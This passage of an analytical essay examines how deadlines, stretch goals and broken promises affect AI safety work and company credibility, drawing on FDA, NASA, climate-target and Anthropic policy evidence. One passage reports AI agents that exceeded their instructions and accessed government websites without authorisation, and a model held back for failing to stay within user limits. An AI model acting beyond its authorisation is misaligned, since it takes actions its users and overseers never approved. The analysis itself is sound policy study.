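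Earlier research, which Knowles and colleagues review, found a larger effect of short deadlines than they did, and the opposite effect of having no deadline. Tversky and Shafir (1992) offered students $5 to return a long questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60 percent returned it, compared with 42 percent of those given three weeks and 25 percent of those given no deadline. Knowles and colleagues think the results may differ because their own letter lay around the house as a reminder, or because people treat a favour to charity differently from a job that pays them.

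Taubinsky (2014) also tested reminders. Without a reminder, 42 percent of people who had 21 days to complete a survey did so, compared with 59 percent of those who had two days. A reminder raised completion by 31 percentage points for the long deadline and 15 points for the short one, to about 73 and 74 percent. The length of the deadline therefore hardly mattered once people got a reminder.

This suggests that when safety work is late because busy people forgot about it, a simple weekly reminder from a manager may achieve as much as a tight public deadline. A reminder won't help if the work is late because the product team took the engineers, unless those engineers return.

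### Why people misjudge how long work will take

The participants who started late and ran out of time made a common mistake that psychologists call the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their own work will take, even though they know that similar work has usually run late. They imagine each step going roughly as planned and don't allow for a sick colleague, a broken server or a week spent waiting for a decision.

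This makes it hard to set a target that is ambitious but achievable. The staff Anthropic consulted about its Roadmap goals know the work best, but they are also the most likely to picture it going well. If they are too optimistic, a goal managers consider merely ambitious may be nearly impossible, and the evidence on stretch goals suggests people will gradually stop trying to reach it.

Reference-class forecasting is a way to correct for this. Instead of imagining how the new project will go, a forecaster finds a group of similar past projects and checks how long they took. In an invented example, a team thinks it can build a monitoring tool in ten weeks. Its company's last ten software projects took 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0 and 3.0 times as long as their teams had estimated. Applying these ratios to the ten-week estimate gives the following odds:

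| Deadline | Past projects that would have met it |
|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 0 of 10 |
| 10 weeks | 2 of 10 |
| 13 weeks | 5 of 10 |
| 17 weeks | 8 of 10 |

A manager who wants an even chance of meeting the deadline needs to allow 13 weeks. If she uses the team's estimate of ten weeks, the chance is one in five. If she cuts that to eight weeks to add pressure, she sets a deadline that none of the past projects would have met.

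This also affects the effort calculation in "Why would a company set a deadline it may well miss?", which depends on the company knowing how long the task would take on average. If its estimate is off by a few weeks, the deadline may motivate hardly anyone.

### Forecasting research that nobody has done before

Reference-class forecasting works best for projects that organisations carry out repeatedly, such as building roads or replacing payroll software, but safety researchers often attempt things that few people have tried. A team estimating how long it will take to show that a model isn't hiding its intentions may find no completed project to base the estimate on.

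Projects that look alike can turn out very differently. Anthropic's red-teaming method and the tests of its own safety arguments both involved trying to break something the company relied on, but it finished the first early and fell short on the second. Those two cases alone would give a forecaster little basis for predicting a third.

Anyone who studies only finished projects will also set deadlines that are much more aggressive than they look, because abandoned projects have no completion time and are left out. Suppose a laboratory has started ten research projects. Six took 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 months, and the laboratory gave up on the other four. Five of the six finished projects took nine months or less, so a nine-month deadline seems to have an 83 percent chance of success. Counting all ten projects, the chance is 50 percent.

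Gary and colleagues make the same complaint about business books that recommend stretch goals. The writers choose successful companies and describe their bold goals, but don't count the companies that set equally bold goals and failed.

A team can still use past experience to plan part of a new project. Anthropic could have used other software projects to estimate how long it would take to fit its classifiers into its products, though not how long it would take to invent better ones. The company could then give a firm date for the familiar work and a wide range for the research, instead of a single date for both. It would need to keep its records up to date, because AI tools may now do some of the programming faster than people did on earlier projects.

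### What applies to months of safety research?

The survey experiments mainly tested whether people remember a small task and bother to do it. Alignment researchers are unlikely to forget a project they work on every day. But safety also depends on many small jobs that nobody feels strongly about, such as removing a former employee's access or answering an outside evaluator's email, and short deadlines and reminders may help with those. Karnofsky's worry that Anthropic neglected the dull side of security suggests that such jobs deserve more attention than they get.

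Specific, difficult goals should help most when people know what to do. Anthropic's campaign to fix thousands of internal security issues is a reasonable match, because engineers can see which problems remain and an extra day of work usually fixes more of them. Such goals may help less in the search for a new alignment method, where an extra day may produce nothing and a researcher under pressure to show progress may abandon a good idea too soon.

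The airline simulation is closer to that kind of research, because players had to find a strategy while the results of earlier decisions were still coming in. It differs from real research mainly in that it was much shorter and its goals never changed. Players with an impossible target couldn't ask for more staff or a later date, whereas Anthropic's managers can, and they have moved one Roadmap date and retired another goal. Gary and colleagues point out that lowering an unreachable goal may restore people's commitment, but that doing so repeatedly may let a company's standards slide.

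In Karnofsky's account, the biggest obstacle is getting busy departments with different priorities to cooperate. Participants in these experiments didn't face it, because they worked alone or in teams of two or three with a shared goal. Public goals could therefore be more useful in a large company than the experiments suggest, but so far the evidence for that comes mainly from Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic.

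## What does deadline pressure do to the quality of safety work?

Deadline pressure can damage safety work in three ways. Birch, the invented company, promised that by 30 June a monitor would check every action its AI systems take. Its engineers could rush the monitor and leave faults in it. They could build it properly but neglect other security work that has no deadline. Or its managers could persuade themselves that a monitor covering most actions fulfils the promise. In all three cases, Birch would announce on 30 June that it had met its deadline.

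The best evidence on rushing comes from drug regulation, where researchers can look up what happened to patients after regulators made decisions close to a deadline.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. Under a law passed that year, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines. It had six months to review a priority drug and 12 months to review any other. Congress later cut the 12 months to ten. If the FDA reviewed fewer than nine in ten drugs on time, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

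Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, found more safety problems among drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline than among drugs it approved at other times. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, denied that the deadlines affected safety, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA also found mistakes in the study's data. Carpenter admitted them and published new figures, but he stood by his conclusion and said the FDA's records contained errors too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

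In the corrected data, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near the FDA's deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*. Those rates represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors could change the result. If five of the 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be 10 and 7 percent.

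In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) followed 337 drugs and compared those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved earlier or later in the review. They adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience. The ranges in this table are calculated from the standard errors they reported.

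| Later event | Odds for near-deadline drugs, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning, for a serious side effect | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Some form of the drug discontinued, for any reason | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The near-deadline drugs did worse, but the ranges are so wide that the study says little about how much worse.

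The deadlines affected when the FDA approved drugs. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six, when the deadline fell, as in month four. By month eight, the chance of approval had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. For drugs from before 1992, the chance did not peak at six months. When Congress moved the deadline for other drugs from 12 months to 10, the peak for those drugs moved with it.

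Researchers dispute whether this harmed patients. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 study after correcting what they called clear errors and adding variables it had left out. They found the link between deadlines and safety problems "neither robust nor statistically significant". A missing variable could create such a link. For example, a drug with ambiguous trial results may take reviewers right up to the deadline and also turn out to be dangerous, even if nobody rushed. Nardinelli was among the FDA officials who had challenged the 2008 study, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

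Carpenter and his co-authors suggested that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the warnings and instructions on the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had to rush labels and had too little time to consult outside advisers. Once the FDA had deadlines, it was less likely to send drugs to an advisory committee. But the evidence that drugs approved near their deadlines got less outside advice than other drugs is weak, because the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two models Carpenter's team used.

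### Rushing to clear the desk

Drug regulators also seem to rush when no rule sets a date. Cohen, Gurun and Li found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020) that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia made 18.6 percent of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

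Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of harmful effects than drugs approved in other months. In the United States, reports per December drug rose by another 10 percent when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher. Drugs due for a decision in December, judging by their application dates, had no more reports than others, which suggests that companies were not timing their riskiest applications for a busy month. December drugs were no more novel either. The extra reports seem to depend on when regulators made the decision, which is consistent with regulators rushing through pending applications.

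These results have their own weakness, because a drug can attract more reports simply by having more users. Cohen and colleagues adjusted for this in the American data and still found the effect. Their findings make rushing a more plausible explanation for Carpenter's results, but they studied different dates from his, so they don't settle the dispute about formal deadlines.

Both groups think regulators accept this risk because people notice a missed date or a low approval count immediately, while a bad approval may take years to discover. A safety team at an AI company faces the same imbalance. It also has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes than a regulator that handles dozens of similar applications a year.

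### Columbia and the space station date

NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module for the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The White House and Congress had put the agency on probation, and it had to prove it could keep to a schedule and budget. Managers "brushed aside" suggestions that the date would be hard to meet, according to the official accident report, as quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003). NASA gave staff a screen saver that counted down to the launch.

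In October 2002, a piece of insulating foam fell from a space shuttle's fuel tank during launch and gouged one of the boosters. NASA would normally have classed this as an in-flight anomaly, but it only told the fuel tank team to look into it, and the date for finishing that work slipped until after the next two flights. On the second of those flights, in January 2003, foam hit Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

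The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "intense schedule pressure driven by an artificial requirement" to deliver the Node 2 module by a certain date. It found that this goal encouraged managers to keep flying after the October foam strike. NASA let the deadline for the safety work slip but kept flying to meet the Node 2 date.

Schedule pressure can't fully explain the Columbia accident, since shuttles had been losing foam since the 1980s and managers had long treated it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board was cautious, writing that schedule pressure at times "appeared to cut short" engineers' efforts to fix the foam. It was also explaining a single accident and had no similar agency without deadlines to compare NASA with.

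Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the Columbia accident investigation, said that every manager had denied there was schedule pressure, while every worker had reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). Steven Wallace, another member of the investigation board, said at a briefing published by SpaceRef that there was a line between building morale and "another subtle form of pressure". Executives who say their deadlines do no harm may sincerely believe it, so finding out whether they are right requires asking the people doing the work.

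### The security work that ASL-3 left out

Even if nobody cuts corners, a deadline can draw people away from more important work. Karnofsky worries that this happened with Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, which led the company to focus on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its network.

He says staff read the standard in two ways, and that the looser reading didn't require the data limit while the stricter one was impossible to meet. If so, the data limit, the company's most prominent security project, didn't affect whether it complied. The project may still have made theft harder, and he considers it a reasonable bet.

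He is less sure that model weights deserved so much attention, and takes some of the blame for emphasising them. Many of the small improvements he fears Anthropic neglected would have helped against several kinds of attack, including some that don't involve stealing a model.

A company can meet its deadline and end up less safe than if it had missed it. In an invented example, a company faces a 10 percent yearly chance of a serious breach, and its security team has 100 weeks of staff time. The team has promised to finish a data limit that takes 80 weeks. The first 40 weeks would cut the chance of a breach by 2 percentage points, and the last 40 by only 0.5 points. Every ten weeks of small fixes would cut it by 0.4 points. If the team finishes the data limit and spends the remaining 20 weeks on small fixes, the chance of a breach falls to 6.7 percent. If it stops halfway and spends 60 weeks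 on small fixes, the chance falls to 5.6 percent.

| How the team spends its time | Meets the deadline? | Yearly chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 80 weeks on the data limit, 20 on small fixes | Yes | 6.7% |
| 40 weeks on the data limit, 60 on small fixes | No | 5.6% |
| No deadline, and only 70 weeks of staff time, all on small fixes | None set | 7.2% |

The team would do better to miss its deadline. But as the last row shows, the deadline could still be worthwhile if the company would otherwise have given the team fewer people. Karnofsky credits the ASL-3 standard with expanding Anthropic's security capacity, so ordinary security work there may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk.

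A poorly chosen requirement can also waste the time of the people who care most about safety, because they often do the compliance work. Karnofsky adds that people who think a requirement is unreasonable may comply with its wording but ignore its purpose.

### Why a harsh penalty can hide a danger

If-then commitments create another problem, because the company that must provide the safeguards also decides whether they are due. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that could give much more serious help with weapons, or automate much of AI research, would have required ASL-4 or stricter safeguards. Karnofsky saw no way to have them ready in time, so declaring that a model had reached either threshold would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down.

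He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked these capabilities and that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

A simple model shows where the pressure comes from. Let *q* be the probability, in the company's own view, that its model has crossed the threshold. Admitting this costs the company *L*. If the company denies it and is wrong, it loses *H* on average through accidents, lawsuits and lost trust. A company that considers only its own losses will admit that safeguards are due when

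*qH* > *L*, or *q* > *L*/*H*.

Suppose *H* is 100. If the safeguards are ready and cost 5 to switch on, the company will admit that they are due once it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5 percent. If the safeguards aren't ready and the company would have to pause, at a cost of 60, it will admit they are due only once it thinks the chance is above 60 percent. If a pause would cost more than 100, it will never admit they are due. The penalty of a pause is supposed to get safeguards built on time, but it also makes the company demand more evidence before it agrees that they are due.

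This can happen without anyone lying. When test results are ambiguous, one honest researcher might put *q* at 20 percent and another at 70 percent, and a company with a lot to lose may find the lower estimate more convincing or ask for another trial.

Anthropic's decision to switch on its ASL-3 defences while the evidence of danger was still unclear fits the model. It could be cautious because the defences were ready to use, whereas the same caution over ASL-4 might have meant a long pause. But this is only one decision, and a company that was just careful would have done the same.

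Under Karnofsky's solution, a worrying conclusion in one of Anthropic's Risk Reports doesn't automatically trigger a pause, so he expects the company to find it easier to be honest. This removes one reason to understate the risk, but the company still has an interest in reassuring the customers and regulators who read the reports. Removing the automatic pause also removes some of the pressure to build the safeguards.

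When a deadline arrives, a company can lower its standard for what counts as finished. After the Columbia accident, NASA publicly committed to everything the investigators had recommended before shuttles could fly again. A critique published by SpaceRef argued that an agency that has made such a public commitment finds backing off "unpalatable", so it accepts its own "best-effort" and appears to have met the goal. Anthropic's narrowed Roadmap goals raise the same concern, although Anthropic disclosed what it had left out. The critique recommended that NASA work out how much was feasible before promising anything.

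### When the launch date gives way

A product deadline can force people to stop safety work before it is finished. Testing is especially vulnerable because much of it can't start until the model is ready. If a company plans eight weeks of tests but finishes training three weeks late and keeps its launch date, the testers get five weeks. They need a rule that the launch waits for their results, because a deadline of their own won't give them more time.

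OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would hold back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. It had planned to release the model in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users set and for telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

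Jain described a trade-off between staying within those limits and avoiding "laziness". A model that gives up at every obstacle isn't much use, but one that keeps pushing may do things nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, so OpenAI was holding back a product with an improvement customers would probably value.

OpenAI delayed the model in unusual circumstances. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A late launch is normally more visible than a weak safeguard, but that week another misbehaving model would have been front-page news. The decision shows that a company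 can put a safety standard ahead of a launch date when it is under close scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence of what a company would do under less scrutiny.

Outsiders also can't tell how firm the standard was, because Jain's statement didn't explain how OpenAI measured the shortfall or what score would have been good enough.

### Is rushed safety work better than none?

The main argument for accepting some rushed work is that, without a deadline, much of it would never get done. For years before 1992, critics complained that the FDA was too slow to approve drugs it would eventually accept, and patients went without them in the meantime. KFF Health News reported that the average review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. The extra staff paid for by the fees probably account for some of that improvement. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that, even if their findings on safety are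 right, the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

The argument is stronger for AI safety, where work that isn't rushed may never get done. Suppose a thorough check of a model would catch 90 percent of serious flaws, but without a deadline the team does it only half the time, so it catches 45 percent on average. A deadline that produces a hasty check every time, catching 70 percent, is better.

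But this assumes that the company would release the model either way. If it would otherwise have kept an unchecked model in a small trial, the hasty check leads it to release the model with the 30 percent of flaws that the check missed. A rushed monitor usually leaves a company somewhat safer than no monitor, provided that nobody relaxes because of it, but a rushed test can leave the public worse off than no test because people treat a pass as permission to release the model.

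A company could therefore promise to publish its test results by a certain date, whatever they are, instead of promising that the model will pass. The testers would still have a reason to start, but less reason to lower the standard at the end.

When an AI company finishes safety work in the last days before a deadline, it could also have someone check the work again a few weeks later, before anyone relies on it. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar "holding tank" for drugs approved during a year-end rush, which would get one more review in early January before going on sale.

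Milder pressure may also improve the work. When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 defences, it wrote a report explaining why it believed they met the standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, says that gathering the evidence in one place showed the company where its defences were weakest. Anthropic can still loosen them, but when someone has since proposed doing so, colleagues have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

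## When does a missed deadline damage credibility?

A missed deadline damages a company's credibility if it makes outsiders think the company is less likely to keep its next promise. How much they should change their minds depends on how often an honest company would have missed the same deadline.

### What one miss should do to trust

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Outsiders see a 70 percent chance that a company is sincere, meaning that it intends to meet its dates and works towards them. An insincere company sets dates mainly for publicity and meets 20 percent of them.

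Suppose a sincere company meets 90 percent of its dates. Among 100 such companies, 70 are sincere and 7 of those miss a given date. The other 30 are insincere and 24 of them miss. Only 7 of the 31 companies that miss are sincere, so one miss cuts belief in the company's sincerity from 70 to about 23 percent. In general, if a sincere company misses with probability *m*,

P(sincere | miss) = 0.7*m* / (0.7*m* + 0.3 × 0.8).

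Now suppose the company says it has an even chance of meeting its dates, so that *m* is 0.5. Of the 70 sincere companies, 35 miss, along with the same 24 insincere ones. After a miss, belief that the company is sincere falls only to 59 percent.

| What outsiders see | Belief in sincerity, dates a sincere company meets 90% of the time | Belief in sincerity, dates announced as even odds |
|---|---|---|
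| Nothing yet | 70% | 70% |
| One date met | 91% | 85% |
| One miss | 23% | 59% |
| Two misses | 4% | 48% |
| Three misses | 0.5% | 36% |

Announcing that a date has only a 50 percent chance of being met protects a company's credibility if it misses, but earns it less trust if it succeeds. On average, a sincere company that sets one date it has a 90 percent chance of meeting will raise belief in its sincerity to 84 percent, compared with 72 percent for one date with even odds. A new company that wants to prove itself should therefore start with dates it will nearly always meet.

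A company can also be sincere about its dates without being reliable. Before any miss, outsiders should expect the first company to meet its next date 69 percent of the time and the even-odds company 41 percent of the time. After one miss each, the figures fall to 36 and 38 percent. The even-odds company keeps its reputation for honesty, but a customer who needs the work by a certain day could never have relied much on its dates.

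### Could an insincere company hide behind the odds?

The example assumes that an insincere company meets 20 percent of its dates however hard they are. This is doubtful, because a company that barely tries should do worse on harder dates. If an insincere company meets only 5 percent of the dates that a sincere company has an even chance of meeting, then meeting one raises belief in a company's sincerity to 96 percent, more than meeting an easier date does. How much trust a company earns by meeting an ambitious date therefore depends on whether it could have done so without trying.

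An insincere company could also commit to something easy, such as a document it has nearly finished, and claim it has only an even chance of meeting the deadline. If it then meets half of these deadlines, as a sincere company would, outsiders can't tell from a success or a miss whether it is sincere.

Announcing even odds of meeting a deadline may itself be a warning sign, since insincere companies have the most use for an excuse. If they do this twice as often as sincere companies, belief that a company is sincere should fall from 70 to 54 percent when it makes the announcement, and to 42 percent after one missed deadline.

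Outsiders can test a company's confidence labels once it has used enough of them. An honest company that gives itself even odds on each of 20 independent deadlines should meet about ten. An insincere company that meets only a fifth of its deadlines would meet about four of the 20, and an honest one would do that badly less than 1 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the label "moderate confidence", but Anthropic has closed only two goals with that label, too few to run this test yet.

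### What should make a miss count for more?

The wording of a promise matters because outsiders use it to judge how often a sincere company would fail to keep it. A company that says it "will" finish by June encourages them to assume it has about a 90 percent chance of doing so. If it instead publishes June as a target alongside a more cautious estimate, it encourages them to assume the odds of meeting the target are about even.

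Advance warning of a miss limits the damage to credibility because a sincere company has more reason to give it. Suppose sincere companies warn people before 80 percent of their misses and insincere ones before 30 percent. After one miss on a firm date, belief that the company is sincere falls to 44 percent if it gave warning and to 8 percent if it didn't.

An explanation for a missed deadline should restore trust only if an insincere company would struggle to give the same one. Any company can blame a late supplier, so the claim needs support such as delivery records showing the delay, which a company whose supplier was on time would not have.

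The damage from repeated misses adds up quickly if the misses have separate causes. In the table, each miss counts as independent. If one security emergency makes a company miss three dates in a month, outsiders should treat this more like one miss than three.

Reliance works differently, because it determines what a loss of trust leads people to do. Suppose a researcher would gain *G* by joining a sincere company and lose *L* by joining an insincere one. If *q* is her belief that the company is sincere, she should join when

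*qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or *q* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

Someone who would lose twice as much from a broken promise as she would gain from a kept one needs to be 67 percent sure the promise will be kept before she joins. If her confidence falls from 70 to 59 percent, she will stay away, while someone with as much to gain as to lose would still join. People who have already acted on a promise may also feel wronged by a change that barely surprises anyone else.

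### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The most contested case in AI safety involved a condition rather than a calendar date. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections. It had not declared that any model had reached the level that would have forced a pause, so it withdrew the commitment before it came due.

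Anthropic's original promise to pause training sounded firm. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy as saying that the AI Safety Level (ASL) system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures couldn't keep up. When a critic complained in an online discussion that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the critic evidently hadn't read it. He quoted a passage saying "we commit to pause". Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Mowshowitz collected both accounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

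But the policy always had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Mowshowitz points out that version 3.0 goes further by allowing Anthropic to reach a dangerous threshold before anyone else does.

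Hubinger says he claimed only that the text stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them. This is a fair reading of some of his words, but the critic had asked when the company would *actually* pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who thinks version 3.0 is an improvement, conceded more, writing that the early text and many staff statements presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments", and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. His admission is stronger evidence than the critics' memories because he works for the company and supports the change.

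Readers who knew about the escape clause should have expected even a sincere company to drop the commitment in some circumstances. Readers who had talked to staff had reason to think Anthropic almost never would, so the same announcement should have damaged their trust in the company much more.

### Did people rely on the promise?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the firm impression to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and advocate voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but he did not see how it had made regulation less likely, because its supporters wanted lawmakers to copy it.

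Habryka says people in AI safety also relied on Anthropic's security commitment when they argued about strategy. Anthropic employees told him the company was aiming to withstand hackers backed by foreign states and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He recalls people arguing that America had to build powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal the models, they cited Anthropic's commitment to protect them. He thinks some would have chosen different strategies if they had known the goal was unrealistic.

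Karnofsky, replying to a similar complaint, said he suspected there was some truth in it but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what and who made important decisions because of it. Both sides are working largely from memory. Some people probably relied on the promise, but the evidence doesn't show how many or how much they lost.

### Did Anthropic give warning and a reason that others can check?

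Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the commitment, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking it later. Under the warning model above, the advance notice should count in the company's favour.

Outsiders got much less warning than employees. Thomas said that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and near-final drafts for at least three months before its release. Outsiders may have kept relying for about a year on a promise that employees were debating whether to remove. Karnofsky cites the same long process as evidence that Anthropic can't revise its policy whenever it likes.

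Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, justified the change by citing competition. He told Time that stopping training at Anthropic wouldn't help anyone, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy adds that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar concerns.

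Anyone can check that Anthropic's rivals kept training models, but no one can check whether the world would be less safe if Anthropic stopped. The escape clause also shows that Anthropic had considered rivals when it made the promise, so competition was not a surprise. Kaplan's argument does more to explain why the company didn't want to pause than why it had said it would.

Anthropic says it knew that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, but hoped governments would see the danger and help in time. Governments moved more slowly than it hoped, which is easy to verify and makes the original promise look more like an optimistic forecast than a deception.

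Karnofsky writes that the change was instead mainly about fixing design flaws, such as the pressure to play down what a model could do, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already known. Competition and design flaws could both have mattered. But outsiders can't see the internal problems he describes, so they have to take his main explanation largely on trust.

### Has Anthropic done this before?

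Many people once believed that Anthropic would avoid advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. It later released some of the most capable models in the world, and its defenders said it had never promised not to. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that in 2022 employees cited this supposed restraint to justify working for a company in the AI race, and that after the company abandoned it, they cited the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. Someone with his experience would count version 3.0 of that policy as the company's second miss.

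Anthropic may also have missed a smaller commitment, cited by Hubinger, to work out by the time it reached ASL-3 what would make it stop scaling after that. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards. That means Anthropic missed the commitment, unless an earlier revision had already withdrawn it.

Anthropic promised the ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, spent heavily on building them, and switched them on before it was sure they were necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, therefore went too far when he wrote that, as far as he could recall, every AI company that promised to do something safe and expensive in the future had backed out when the time came, with one partial exception. Anthropic's record suggests that it keeps expensive promises when they are compatible with staying in the AI race, which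 the promise to pause was not.

### Should people judge the change on its merits?

Karnofsky wishes people would ask only whether a revision makes the policy better, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not to change policies in general. He always saw the original policy as a first version, and he worries that people will stop admitting mistakes if every correction looks dishonourable.

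Williams and Freund came round to a similar view after a "rather negative" first reaction. They see three things Anthropic could have done:

- It could have kept the commitment and actually paused, which would have meant falling behind.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
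- It could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and offered something in return.

They prefer the last, and they value the Roadmap and Risk Reports that came with it. They also worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had always doubted that it would pause. They write that Anthropic's ability to regain trust will depend on whether it follows the new policy.

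Even Habryka agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls unworkable, but he still thinks the company should answer for breaking its promise. These positions are compatible. Version 3.0 may be a better policy, but dropping the old commitment still shows what Anthropic does when a promise becomes very hard to keep, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on its next one.

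Karnofsky's approach would also weaken the fear of embarrassment that he relies on to make public goals work. Mowshowitz argues that public anger enforced the old commitments, so a company can't treat that anger as a reason to stop making them. A reasonable middle position is that every broken promise should damage a company's credibility, but less when the company gives warning and a reason that others can check.

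Mowshowitz also committed to saying publicly that he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever pauses for an extended period at an important cost to itself. On 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). He had doubted that it would show this kind of restraint without a binding commitment. It isn't yet clear that the pause will be long or costly enough to meet that condition. Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), even as criticism grew among the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

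### Does anyone notice a missed target?

People can lose trust over a missed deadline only if they hear about it. Companies have been setting public climate targets for much longer than AI safety goals, and many of those targets were due in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set emissions-cutting targets for that year. Each target covered at least 80 percent of a company's own emissions or of those from the energy it buys, and the average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

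| Outcome | Companies | Share | Companies with news coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 61% | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% | 0 |

A target counted as having disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before its end date without having met it. For example, when 2020 came, the Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its old target in its financial statements and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

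Companies had replaced some of the 320 vanished 2020 targets with more ambitious ones, so not all of them had been missed. But among those whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from reported emissions, 63 percent would have been missed. If that share held for all 320, the true failure rate would be about 28 percent instead of 8 percent.

The companies that failed seldom publicized the failure. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 companies admitted the failure in them. Twelve companies in the whole sample issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had succeeded.

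Companies that missed their targets also faced no clear penalty. Their share prices and trading volumes did not change significantly after the results came out. Compared with companies that had met their targets, they saw no significant change in the tone of their news coverage, their environmental ratings or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets years earlier had improved both the coverage and the ratings, so a company could benefit from making a promise and lose little by breaking it.

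Only 88 companies openly failed, so the study could have missed modest penalties. The companies also reported their own progress, and those with targets were already larger and greener than average. Jiang and colleagues checked whether the pandemic or very ambitious targets could explain the lack of a reaction, and found that neither did. In one result that fits the Bayesian example, a rating agency gave significantly lower environmental scores to companies that had missed *unambitious* targets. The study made many comparisons, though, so this one result could easily be chance.

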